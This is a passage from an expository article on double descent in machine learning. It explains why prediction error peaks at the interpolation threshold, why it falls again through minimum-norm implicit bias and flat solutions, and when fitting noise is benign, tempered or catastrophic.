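The formula for prediction error multiplies three factors, so the error peaks only when all three are present in the same direction: the training examples vary only slightly along it, new inputs extend along it, and the training answers contain errors that line up with it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by removing one factor at a time, using artificial data and three public datasets on Californian house prices, diabetes and life expectancy. As they varied the number of training examples, the error of ordinary linear regression peaked sharply at the threshold on every dataset.

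To remove the first factor, they set every singular value below a cutoff to zero, so the fit ignored the weak directions. For the second, they projected the new inputs onto the strongest directions in the training data. For the third, they fitted a linear model to the whole dataset and replaced every answer with that model's prediction, which made the true relationship exactly linear. They report that each change prevented double descent on all four datasets.

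Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues wrote more cautiously in a later workshop paper, *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, that each change "partially or wholly" prevents the peak. How well the first two work depends on how many weak directions the experimenter removes, and a low cutoff leaves some in place. The third always works because the whole sum is zero when the answers contain no errors. A ridge penalty, which penalizes large coefficients, is a gentler version of the first change because it keeps the fit from dividing by numbers close to zero.

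The results of these experiments follow from the algebra, but the experiments also show that ordinary datasets meet all three conditions, which the algebra can't establish. *Double Descent Demystified*, an expanded version of the work in ICLR Blogposts, also tests how much the direction of the errors matters. Changing the training answers so that their errors lined up with the weakest directions made the test error 10 to 1,000 times larger and left the training error unchanged. *Double descent in quantum kernel methods* (2025) repeats the three removals for models that compute their features with quantum circuits, with similar results.

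### Peaks without label noise

The errors in the third condition are those that even the best model of the given kind would make, whether or not they are random. They can come from noise, a missing feature, or fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

In Belkin and colleagues' exact result, if a model omits some of the features that determine the answer, $\sigma^2$ in the variance formulas becomes $\sigma^2$ plus the sum of the squared coefficients of the omitted features. The features are independent in this setting, so the contribution of the omitted ones is unrelated to anything in the model and disturbs the fit just as noise would.

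One of their illustrations has 100 relevant features, squared coefficients that add up to 1, a noise variance of 0.04 and 40 training examples. By their formula, a model with 38 randomly chosen features has an expected squared error of 25.7. Without noise the error would still be 24.2, so the 62 features left out cause nearly all of it. Predicting zero every time would give an error of 1.04.

They also analysed a model with no noise at all, in which the true function is a sum of $D$ waves and the fit uses a random selection of $p$ of them. For large problems with more waves than measurements, the expected error approaches

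$$1 - \frac{n}{D}\left(2 - \frac{p\,(1-n/D)}{p-n}\right).$$

With 256 measurements and 1,024 waves in total, this is about 12.7 when the model uses 260 waves and 0.75 when it uses all of them. This explains the noise-free peak in the 2018 experiment on a circle, where a model at the threshold lacked many of the frequencies in the true function. Something similar probably happened with the handwritten digits. Their labels are nearly all correct, but no combination of 10,000 random waves is likely to exactly match the rule that connects images to digits.

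If the model includes every relevant feature and the data has no noise, the peak disappears. The only exact fit at the threshold then has the true coefficients, so its predictions are perfect however small the singular values are.

In 2023, Tom Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic found a peak in error in small autoencoders, networks that compress their inputs and then try to reconstruct them. Because each input was its own target, the training data contained no noise. Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues point out that many theories of the peak had assumed random noise, so it was unclear whether to expect this result. They suggest that the errors arise because even the best network of that size may be unable to reconstruct every input. For a nonlinear network, this is an argument by analogy. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), rigorous accounts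 of the peak exist for tractable models such as linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but there is still no complete theory.

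## Why error falls again as the model grows further

Beyond the interpolation threshold, a linear model can fit the training data exactly in many ways, and these fits make different predictions for new inputs. Test error therefore depends on which fit the training procedure reaches.

### Choosing among exact fits

Suppose the training data consist of a single input, (1, 1), with the answer 2. Any two coefficients that add up to 2 fit it exactly. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the training input to the coefficients, so here it changes both by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1), which is the minimum-norm solution. Starting from (3, −3), it ends at (4, −2), which fits just as well. But for the new input (1, −1), the first solution predicts 0 and the second predicts 6.

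In any linear model, gradient descent with small enough steps likewise ends at the exact fit closest to where it started. Starting at zero therefore favours small coefficients, although nobody has added a penalty on large ones. Researchers call such a built-in preference implicit bias or implicit regularization. ("Bias" here means a leaning towards some solutions, which is unrelated to the bias in the bias-variance decomposition.)

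The preference also depends on how the features are scaled. If the second feature were recorded in units a tenth the size, the training input would be (1, 10), and the minimum-norm solution would get 99 percent of its answer from that feature. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* shows how the choice of features and gradient descent each contribute a preference in polynomial regression. It builds the curves from Legendre polynomials, whose typical size shrinks as the degree rises. A high-degree term then needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, so gradient descent fits the data with low-degree terms where possible. With these features, the test error follows the U-shaped curve and then falls again, so a larger polynomial need not swing as wildly as the degree-ten polynomial does at its threshold.

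### Why the coefficients shrink

Adding a feature can never increase the minimum norm, because the old solution still fits the data if the new feature gets a coefficient of zero. Usually the minimum norm falls, because the fit can be spread over more coefficients. Suppose there is one training example, with the answer 6, and every feature equals 1. With one feature, the coefficient is 6 and its square is 36. With two features, the smallest solution has coefficients 3 and 3, and their squares sum to 18. With three, the coefficients are 2, 2 and 2, and their squares sum to 12.

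Sharing also weakens the effect of noise. Suppose the correct answer was 5, and the recorded 6 includes an error of 1. With $k$ features, this error adds $1/k$ to each coefficient. If the features of a new input are +1 or −1 at random, these additions mostly cancel in the prediction, typically leaving an error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 100 features, the new prediction shifts by only about 0.1, although the model still reproduces the recorded 6 exactly. Hastie and colleagues describe the minimum-norm solution as becoming, in a sense, more regularized as features are added. This is why its variance falls beyond the threshold.

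In the illustration by Belkin and colleagues with ten data points, each feature is zero on one side of a randomly placed point and a sloping straight line on the other, so the fitted curve consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. The scaled norm, which fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, is the norm multiplied by the square root of the number of features. The unscaled norm fell from about 110 to 2.5, but much of that drop comes from spreading the weight over more features. Replacing every feature with a hundred copies of itself would cut the unscaled norm to a tenth without changing the curve. Such copying leaves the scaled norm unchanged, so its drop shows that the larger model fits a different and smoother curve, which 40 random kinks could not produce.

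Belkin and colleagues compare choosing the smoothest exact fit to Occam's razor, the rule of favouring the simplest explanation consistent with the facts. A larger family of functions contains more complicated exact fits than a smaller one, but it also contains simpler ones. The number of parameters indicates how complicated a fitted function could be, but the function that training finds need not be that complicated. Preferring smoothness doesn't help unless the true function is also smooth, and Belkin and colleagues say only that this preference "seems appropriate" for the problems they studied.

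### What the small coefficients cost

Features that dilute the noise also dilute the signal. The minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of the $n$ training inputs, so it can use only $n$ of the $p$ dimensions in the space of coefficients. It misses whatever part of the true coefficients lies in the other dimensions. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the training inputs favour no direction, and on average they cover a share $n/p$ of the squared length of the true coefficients. Write $r^2$ for the sum of the squared true coefficients, the signal strength. Hastie and colleagues give the resulting bias as

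$$r^2\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right).$$

Here the training inputs are fixed, and the average is only over the noise in the answers. Averaging over new inputs as well would move part of this term into the variance without changing the total error.

Adding the variance from the previous section gives the excess error, meaning the error beyond the noise in the new answers. Belkin and colleagues proved the exact version for Gaussian features in their paper on two linear models:

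$$r^2\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right)+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\qquad (p\ge n+2).$$

With 100 examples, a noise variance of 1 and a signal strength of 5, the values are:

| Features | Bias | Variance | Excess error | Squared norm of fitted coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 15.7 |
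| 200 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

Beyond the peak, the error falls to a minimum of about 3.5 near 180 features and then rises slowly towards 5, the error of always predicting zero. A very large model makes nearly that prediction because its coefficients are too small to capture the signal. Hastie and colleagues show that, for large $n$ and $p$, every model beyond the threshold does worse than predicting zero if the signal strength is no greater than the noise variance.

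In the simplest model, error peaks and then falls again, but it is still lowest below the threshold. Shrinking coefficients therefore explain why error comes down from the peak, but not why the largest models so often beat the best small one in the 2018 experiments.

The setting also unfairly disadvantages large models. Each row of the table is a separate problem whose true rule uses exactly the features the model has. When a model has ten features, for example, the true rule uses those same ten, so models below the threshold have no bias that more features could remove.

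### What makes the largest model the best one

In most real problems, a small model leaves out relevant information, and Hastie and colleagues call such a model misspecified. In the previous section's example, with 40 training examples and features drawn at random from 100 relevant ones, no model below the threshold does better than predicting zero, which gives an error of 1.04. The same formula gives an error of 0.67 for the model with all 100 features. Each extra feature beyond the threshold supplies missing information and adds a dimension over which the noise can spread.

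The result depends on choosing the features at random. Belkin and colleagues contrast this with a "prescient" choice, in which someone knows which features matter most and adds those first. In their example, the squared coefficient of the $j$-th feature is proportional to $1/j^2$. By their formula, the best model then has about 14 features and an error of 0.12, while using all 100 gives an error of 0.67, so the textbook advice to keep models small still holds in the prescient case. They associate the random case with machine learning, where features are plentiful but individually weak, and the prescient case with scientific work in which people design or select features carefully.

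Hastie and colleagues make the same point with a model that has an unlimited supply of features. With $\gamma = p/n$ features per example, the features miss a share $(1+\gamma)^{-a}$ of the signal, so a larger $a$ means that the first few features capture more. The signal strength is again 5 and the noise variance 1. For $a = 5$, their formula gives a lowest error of about 2.2, at 0.4 features per example, and no model beyond the threshold has an error below 3.5. For $a = 1.5$, the first few features capture less. The best model below the threshold then has an error of 4.9, while the best model overall has a slightly lower error of 4.3, at about 3.5 features per example. If the model keeps growing past that point, its error rises towards 5 again.

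Error keeps falling in the latent space model because its features overlap. A few hidden factors determine the answer, and each feature is a mixture of those factors plus its own noise, much as each question in a long exam imperfectly measures a few underlying skills. More features provide more measurements of the same factors, so the noise averages out. Beyond the threshold, the error falls steadily as features are added and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many.

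In that limit, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the hidden factors, with a mild penalty that comes from the noise in the features. In the version that Hastie and colleagues study, with 20 factors and 400 examples, the penalty shrinks each factor's effect by about 5 percent. In the independent case, by contrast, a model with ten features per example loses 90 percent of the signal.

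Large models have the lowest error when features are correlated and the answer depends mainly on the directions in which inputs vary most. Correlation alone is not enough, because Hastie and colleagues find much the same behaviour as with independent features when the true coefficients are spread evenly over the strong and weak directions in the data. Dependence on the strong directions seems plausible for photographs or speech, where thousands of measurements reflect a much smaller number of causes, and it would fit the 2018 curves that kept falling as models grew.

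### From linear models to networks

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so none of these formulas apply to it directly. The usual bridge is an approximation around the starting point. Write $f(z;\theta)$ for the output on input $z$ with weights $\theta$, $\theta_0$ for the random starting weights, and $\beta$ for the total change in the weights during training. If that change is small,

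$$f(z;\theta_0+\beta)\approx f(z;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta_0)\cdot\beta.$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta_0)$ measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in one weight. The entries depend only on the input and the starting weights, so they can serve as fixed features, with $\beta$ as their coefficients. Training the network then becomes linear regression with one feature per weight. Since $\beta$ starts at zero, gradient descent reaches the exact fit that changes the weights least. The neural tangent kernel is the similarity between two inputs as measured by these features, and theorists often use that name for the whole approach.

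A very large network can learn a task while its weights hardly move. It has so many weights that each needs to change only slightly for their combined effect to fit the data.

Hastie and colleagues get from a network to their formulas in two steps. They first replace the network with its linear approximation, which other researchers have proved accurate for very large networks under suitable scaling, a regime known as lazy training. They then replace the gradient features with Gaussian ones that have the same variances and correlations, on the hypothesis that the error stays the same. Researchers have shown that this hypothesis holds in several cases. In one of them, Hastie and colleagues passed random inputs through a layer of random weights and then a suitable nonlinear function, and the limiting error with the resulting features matched that of independent Gaussian features.

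The larger problem is that practical networks are often not lazy. Their weights change enough during training to alter the features, and learning good features is one of the main reasons for using a network. Hastie and colleagues warn that feature learning "could significantly change some aspects" of how an exact fit behaves. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* likewise describes the neural tangent kernel as giving sharp predictions for wide networks, but in a regime where features change little during training.

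Outside that regime, theorists know much less about which solutions gradient descent favours. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* argues that explicit regularization can't explain the success of networks, since they do well without it, but concedes that theoretical understanding of why they predict well is still limited. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that much of the theory concerns shallow or linear networks, or training that uses the whole dataset at every step, which is not how practitioners train. It instead tries to estimate the preference by looking for an explicit penalty that would have the same effect. The minimum-norm account is therefore proven for linear models and lazy networks, but remains a reasonable guess for other networks.

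### The volume of flat solutions

In a rival account, error falls mostly because of the network's design. A solution is flat if small changes to its weights barely increase the training error, and sharp if they increase it a lot. Flat solutions occupy more of the space of possible weights than sharp ones, so almost any search is more likely to end in one. If flat solutions also tend to be simple and to predict well, a larger network could predict better just because flat solutions take up a larger share of its space.

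Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains the second descent this way. The evidence comes from Maddox and colleagues, who in 2020 measured the effective dimensionality of trained networks:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ measures how sharply the training error curves upwards in one direction around the solution, and $\alpha$ is a constant. A direction with strong curvature adds nearly 1 to the sum and a flat direction adds nearly 0, so the sum is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. Following their method, Wilson trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, at different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The effective dimensionality rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell along with the test loss. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in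 Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) reports small-scale experiments in which larger networks beyond the threshold also had flatter solutions and better predictions.

These measurements show that flatness and good predictions are correlated, but not whether one causes the other. Flatness can also differ between networks that make identical predictions. In a network with piecewise-linear units, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged (if any offsets are rescaled to match) but changes the curvature. Wilson accepts this objection but argues that flat solutions still have an advantage, because they can be stored with less precision and so compressed more.

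In linear regression with squared error, the curvature depends only on the training inputs, so every exact fit is equally flat. In the example with one training input, (1, 1) and (4, −2) have the same curvature but make very different predictions. Flatness therefore cannot explain why linear regression ends at (1, 1), the better of the two, and Wilson also appeals to the minimum norm when discussing linear models.

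### Picking exact fits at random

To test the importance of gradient descent, Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks without it in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They drew network weights at random until a network classified every training example correctly. This method, which they called guess-and-check, had test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. Their explanation was that exact fits that predict well take up far more of the weight space than exact fits that predict badly. Later papers call this the volume hypothesis.

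The method works only for tiny training sets. A network that chose between two labels at random would label all 16 examples correctly about once in 65,000 tries, and all 32 examples about once in four billion. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the agreement with gradient descent had been shown only on very simple tasks.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similar accuracy of gradient descent and guess-and-check to the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used. They trained 2,000 small image networks by each method to tell zeros from sevens, using 16 training digits. With those starting weights, gradient descent reached 83.6 percent accuracy on new digits and guess-and-check reached 82.8 percent. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 percent,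 while guess-and-check stayed about the same. The original weights were so large that, once a network classified every training digit correctly, its training error signal almost vanished and learning practically stopped.

They also varied network size, which bears directly on the second descent. Wider networks predicted better when trained by gradient descent, but hardly any better when chosen at random. Deeper networks did worse under both methods. Peleg and Hein concluded that the benefit of width comes from gradient descent and the effect of depth from the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) supports the conclusion about width with a mathematical study of a simpler problem, matrix factorization. It reports that guess-and-check gets worse there as width grows and is provably inferior to gradient descent, although it improves with depth. Wilson,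 writing after Peleg and Hein, still cites Chiang and colleagues as evidence that the biases of stochastic training aren't needed. The other experiment Wilson cites replaced stochastic gradient descent with ordinary gradient descent on the whole dataset, which removes the randomness but keeps the bias toward nearby solutions.

More data narrows the gap between random and trained fits. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a sampling method from physics to estimate how accurate a typical exact fit is on training sets too large for guess-and-check. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and classified ten kinds of digits or clothing. For the basic network on digits, the typical random fit and gradient descent on the whole training set compared as follows:

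| Training examples | Random exact fit | Gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap also shrank in most of their other comparisons, though it widened slightly for the deeper network on digits between 300 and 600 examples. With 600 examples, gradient training still led by 5 to 14 percentage points in every comparison. Pakman and colleagues conclude that both preferences matter and that the architecture's share grows with the amount of data. Unlike Peleg and Hein, they found that random fits improved with width, but doubling the hidden layer never added more than about two and a half points. Networks with two-valued weights also differ greatly from ordinary ones.

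For networks with continuous weights, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that a uniformly random exact fit can predict well if a much smaller network could explain the data. The argument is that a small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways, because the spare units can take many different weights without disturbing the working ones. These copies fill so much of the weight space that a random exact fit is unlikely to be a bad one. If the small network has width $w$ and depth $d$, and the large one has width $W$ and depth $D$, the chance of a wrong prediction is at most about

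$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

up to constants and logarithms. Doubling the width of the large network roughly quadruples its number of weights but only doubles this limit. The theorem also covers training sets with some wrong labels, even if an adversary picks them, but that adds a term proportional to $W$ times the share of wrong labels. For a wide network, the guarantee is therefore empty unless very few labels are wrong.

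Madhow and Wang thus explain why choosing too large a network may do little harm. But their limit still rises with width, so it doesn't explain why test error falls as a network grows. In the linear models, error falls because of the minimum norm together with informative features. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, greater width likewise helped only with gradient descent.

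## When fitting the noise does no harm

Test error can fall from its peak and still settle well above the lowest error any model could reach. In the earlier example with independent features, the excess error beyond the interpolation threshold never fell below about 3.5, while a perfect model's would be 0. Explaining the second descent therefore doesn't explain benign overfitting, in which a model reproduces every wrong answer in its training data and still predicts nearly as well as possible.

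Nathan Srebro, a co-author of the 2014 paper on widening networks, separated the two questions in lectures that he wrote up with Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues as *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023). They wrote that "we probably understand about 95% of double descent". On their account, adding features beyond the threshold only brings the model closer to one with infinitely many features, as when random waves approximate a kernel machine. If the infinite model predicts well, error unsurprisingly falls as features are added.

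The remaining 5 percent is the question of why the infinite model should predict well after fitting noisy training answers exactly. Gerbelot and colleagues considered this predictable for least squares, thanks to research from the preceding two or three years, but "a big challenge" for anything more general.

### Strong and weak directions

Much of the answer for least squares comes from *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019), which examines which properties of the inputs make the excess error of the minimum-norm solution small. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the covariance matrix are the variances of the inputs along a set of orthogonal directions. They describe the distribution the data come from, whereas the singular values used earlier depend on the particular training set.

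Suppose we set aside the $k$ strongest directions. Bartlett and colleagues measure how many directions effectively remain in two ways, both called effective ranks:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both formulas give the number of directions. Uneven variances lower both values. For ten directions, one with variance 10 and nine with variance 1, $r$ is 1.9 and $R$ is 3.3.

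The split point $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $b$ is a constant greater than 1. Beyond this point, the remaining directions are so numerous, and so similar in strength, that none stands out. They form the weak tail. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the part of the excess error caused by noise is, up to constant factors,

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

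where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This holds as long as $k^*$ is less than a certain fraction of $n$. Otherwise the excess error is at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$. Because the theorem includes a matching lower bound, no cleverer analysis could show the noise to be much less harmful.

The term $k^*/n$ is the textbook variance of a regression with $k^*$ features. The model has to estimate a coefficient for each strong direction, and noise adds error to these estimates.

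The term $n/R_{k^*}$ measures the test error added by fitting the rest of the noise in the tail. Let $S$ be the total variance of the tail. Each training input has a squared length of about $S$ there, and the tails of any two inputs are nearly at right angles because their products mostly cancel over so many directions. The model can therefore fit an error $\varepsilon$ in one answer by adding about $\varepsilon/S$ times the tail of the corresponding input to its coefficients, which hardly changes its predictions for the other training inputs.

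The product of a new input's tail with the tail of a training input averages to zero and has variance $\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i^2$. Each error in the training answers therefore adds about $\sigma^2\sum\lambda_i^2/S^2$ to the expected squared error of the prediction, and all $n$ errors together add about $\sigma^2 n/R_{k^*}$. Fitting noise is harmless when the model can spread it over very many directions that hardly affect its predictions.

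Suppose there are 100 training examples, five strong directions with variance 1 each, and a weak tail with a total variance of 10. If the tail consists of 1,000 directions of equal variance, noise adds about $5/100 + 100/1{,}000 = 0.05 + 0.1$ times the noise variance to the expected test error, up to constants (and provided $b$ is at most 10). Spreading the same total variance over 100,000 directions reduces this to $0.05 + 0.001$. Almost all of that comes from estimating the five strong coefficients, and a model that used only those five features would have the same error from estimating them.

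With only 100 directions in the tail, $r_k$ never reaches $bn$, so there is no split point. The theorem then implies that noise causes substantial harm. Such a model has 105 features for 100 examples, so it is right beside the peak.

### Keeping the signal

To predict well, a model must keep the signal as well as spread the noise thinly. In the earlier example, fitting the noise also added only about 0.1 to the test error of a model with 1,000 independent features of equal variance, but the model lost 90 percent of the signal.

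The theorem has another term for this loss, which is small only if $r_0$ is much smaller than $n$. With 1,000 equal features, $r_0$ is 1,000, but with five strong directions and a tail, the total variance is 15 and the largest variance in any direction is 1, so $r_0$ is only 15. The tail then acts like a ridge penalty of size $S=10$ on the strong directions. Since the 100 training inputs have a total squared component of about 100 along each strong direction, the penalty multiplies its coefficient by about $100/110$, a reduction of about 9 percent. The model loses most of any signal that lies in the tail.

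Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave slightly more general sufficient conditions for Gaussian data in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*. The error approaches the lowest possible value if the directions can be split into strong and weak so that the number of strong directions becomes negligible compared with $n$, $R$ for the weak ones becomes much larger than $n$, and the total variance of the weak ones times the squared length of the true coefficients becomes negligible compared with $n$.

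### Why infinitely many directions may not be enough

These requirements are in tension because the variances have to decrease slowly for the tail to contain many similar directions, but their sum has to stay small.

Suppose the inputs have infinitely many directions and their distribution stays fixed as we collect more data. If the variances follow a power law, $\lambda_k = k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, then $r_k$ is about $k/(\alpha-1)$, and the split point is at about $k^* = (\alpha-1)bn$. For $\alpha = 1.1$, that is $0.1bn$. Since $k^*$ grows in proportion to $n$, $k^*/n$ doesn't shrink, and neither does the harm from noise. With $\alpha = 1$ the variances decrease more slowly, but their sum is infinite, and the theorem requires a finite sum.

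Bartlett and colleagues showed that, among variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only if $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is greater than 1. Even then, the error from fitting the noise falls roughly like $1/\ln n$, so going from a thousand examples to a million only about halves it.

A large but finite number of directions is much more favourable, because the sum of the variances is then finite however slowly they decrease. Bartlett and colleagues start with variances that shrink exponentially and then add the same small variance to each of $p$ directions, as slight independent measurement errors in every feature would. If $p$ grows faster than $n$, overfitting is benign as long as the total added variance is small compared with $n$ but not exponentially small. If the added variance is too small, the number of original directions that stand out above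 it becomes comparable to $n$. They considered this kind of finite case generic and the infinite case unusual.

Ohad Shamir showed in 2022 that benign overfitting depends delicately on the details of the problem. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) measures this sensitivity and shows that changes to the covariance can't by themselves make benign overfitting harmful unless the number of altered directions is proportional to $n$.

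None of this carries over directly to networks. In the lazy regime, a network is a linear model in its gradient features, and their variances can decrease slowly in a space of large but finite dimension, as the theorem requires. But the theorem also assumes that a linear transformation can make an input's components independent of each other, and Bartlett and colleagues point out that gradient features don't satisfy this assumption.

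### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Overfitting that is not benign can still do only limited harm. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) proposed classifying learning methods by the test error they approach as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit.

| Overfitting | Regression error approaches | Classification error approaches | Example of an exact fit |
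| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | the lowest possible | the lowest possible | some weighted averages of all training answers |
| Tempered | a higher, finite value | a higher value, but better than guessing | straight lines joining neighbouring points |
| Catastrophic | infinity | the error of random guessing | a polynomial of degree $n-1$ |

Joining neighbouring training points with straight lines leads to tempered overfitting. A prediction halfway between two points averages their noisy labels, so its variance is $\sigma^2/2$. Closer to one of the points, the prediction depends mostly on that point's label, and the variance approaches $\sigma^2$. More data brings the points closer together, but each prediction still averages at most two labels, so the variance doesn't shrink.

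The weighted averages in the table can show all three kinds of overfitting. They weight each training answer by $1/(\text{distance})^\beta$, which grows without limit near a training point, forcing an exact fit. In $d$ dimensions, overfitting is benign when $\beta = d$. For larger $\beta$ it is tempered, as *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) shows, because the method behaves like nearest-neighbour prediction with a fixed number of neighbours. The error is then at most proportional to the share of wrong labels, up to logarithmic factors. For smaller $\beta$, distant points have too much influence and overfitting can be catastrophic.

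Mallinar and colleagues also calculated the test error of kernel machines. When the variances follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the test error approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$, so the excess error is $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$. This quantifies the harm that Bartlett and colleagues had shown would persist. For the Laplace kernel and for lazy networks with the usual piecewise-linear units, $\alpha$ is $(d+1)/d$, and the excess error is $\sigma^2/d$. In ten dimensions that is a tenth of the noise variance, so overfitting is nearly benign for high-dimensional data. The calculation relies on non-rigorous approximations from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with it.

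For the Gaussian kernel, the variances decrease faster than any power law and overfitting is catastrophic. This does not contradict the 2018 experiments, in which a kernel machine of this kind was the best model for handwritten digits, because those digits had few wrong labels and the classification describes only the limit of unlimited data. In Mallinar and colleagues' simulations, the higher the input dimension, the more data it took before additional data began to increase the error.

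### Where real networks fall

To find out how neural networks overfit, Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. The network fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Its error on correctly labelled test images rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. They found the same tempered pattern with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and even when a small network only had to learn that every input has the same label.

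In these classification tasks, each additional percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one percentage point of test error. This increase is serious if a tenth of the labels are wrong, but small in a carefully labelled dataset. The result is compatible with Gerbelot and colleagues' view that overfitting in practice is often between benign and harmful, and much closer to benign.

Most of the damage happens late in training. Mallinar and colleagues trained a network on inputs whose correct output was always 1, with noise of variance 1 added to the training labels. The test error quickly fell close to its lowest possible value, then rose once the training error dropped below the noise level, because from then on the network could improve its fit only by learning noise. When they stopped training image networks at the best moment, the networks came close to benign behaviour.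 They acknowledged that their datasets were at most moderate in size and that other tasks might give different results.

Later experiments showed where in the network label noise does harm. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) compared networks of many widths, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random, by checking whether images that were nearest neighbours according to one network's hidden units were also close according to another's. In very wide networks, hidden units trained on noisy labels arranged the images almost exactly as those trained on clean labels did. Noise still distorted the final step from hidden units to output, so test error stayed above the level reached with clean labels.

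### Proofs for nonlinear networks

Theorists have proved that some nonlinear networks overfit benignly, mostly when the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026), Kornowski and colleagues proved in 2023 that networks with one hidden layer overfit benignly on a simple task if the inputs have at least about $n^2\log n$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that is about seven million dimensions, up to a constant. With one-dimensional inputs, the same kind of network shows only tempered overfitting.

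Other proofs depend on the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the useful signal relative to the noise in the inputs. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) shows that this ratio determines whether overfitting is benign or harmful in a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends the analysis to training on deliberately altered images. One condition for benign overfitting there is that the number of examples times the square of the ratio be large enough. Both results cover simplified versions of nonlinear models used in practice.

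In real applications, the dimension of the inputs usually stays fixed as data accumulates. Karhadkar and colleagues proved that in this case overfitting is not benign even when the exact fit is nearly as smooth as possible. The fit's excess error stays above a positive constant, no matter how much noisy data there is. They measured smoothness by the size of a function's derivatives up to some order, and their theorem covers a limited range of orders.

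A smooth function that passes through a wrong answer must also be wrong for some distance around it, and this distance is a fixed share of the gap to the next training point. More data shrinks the gaps but adds wrong answers, so the affected regions together always cover the same share of all inputs.

A preference for short descriptions has similar limits. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025) considers a learner that minimizes the combined length of a rule and a list of its mistakes on the training data. In the worst case, the learner's overfitting is tempered at any noise level, and it can become catastrophic if the learner gives the rule's length less and less weight.

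A model that overfits benignly in a fixed dimension needs extremely narrow spikes at the training points on top of an otherwise smooth function. The spikes absorb the noise, as the weak tail does in linear regression. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves that gradient descent, idealized as a continuous process, can find such a function in a network of finite width when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. A few of the hidden units start with ordinary random weights and learn the smooth part. Each of the others initially responds only to inputs in one tiny patch of the sphere, and these units fit the errors that the smooth part leaves.

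They illustrated the mechanism with the kernel machine that the network approaches as it becomes very wide, using inputs on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions. The average excess error fell from 0.143 times the noise variance with 250 examples to 0.0055 times with 4,000. But the patches had radii of only about 0.00025 to 0.000013 on a sphere of radius 1. On this sphere, the width that guarantees success in one version of the theorem grows roughly like $n^{10}$, and the training time roughly like $n^3$.

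The patches also have to shrink as the dataset grows, so the starting weights have to depend on the number of examples, $n$. Practitioners don't start networks this way, and Park and colleagues leave open whether training could produce such localized units from starting weights that don't depend on $n$.

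## Deep networks: model size, training time and amount of data

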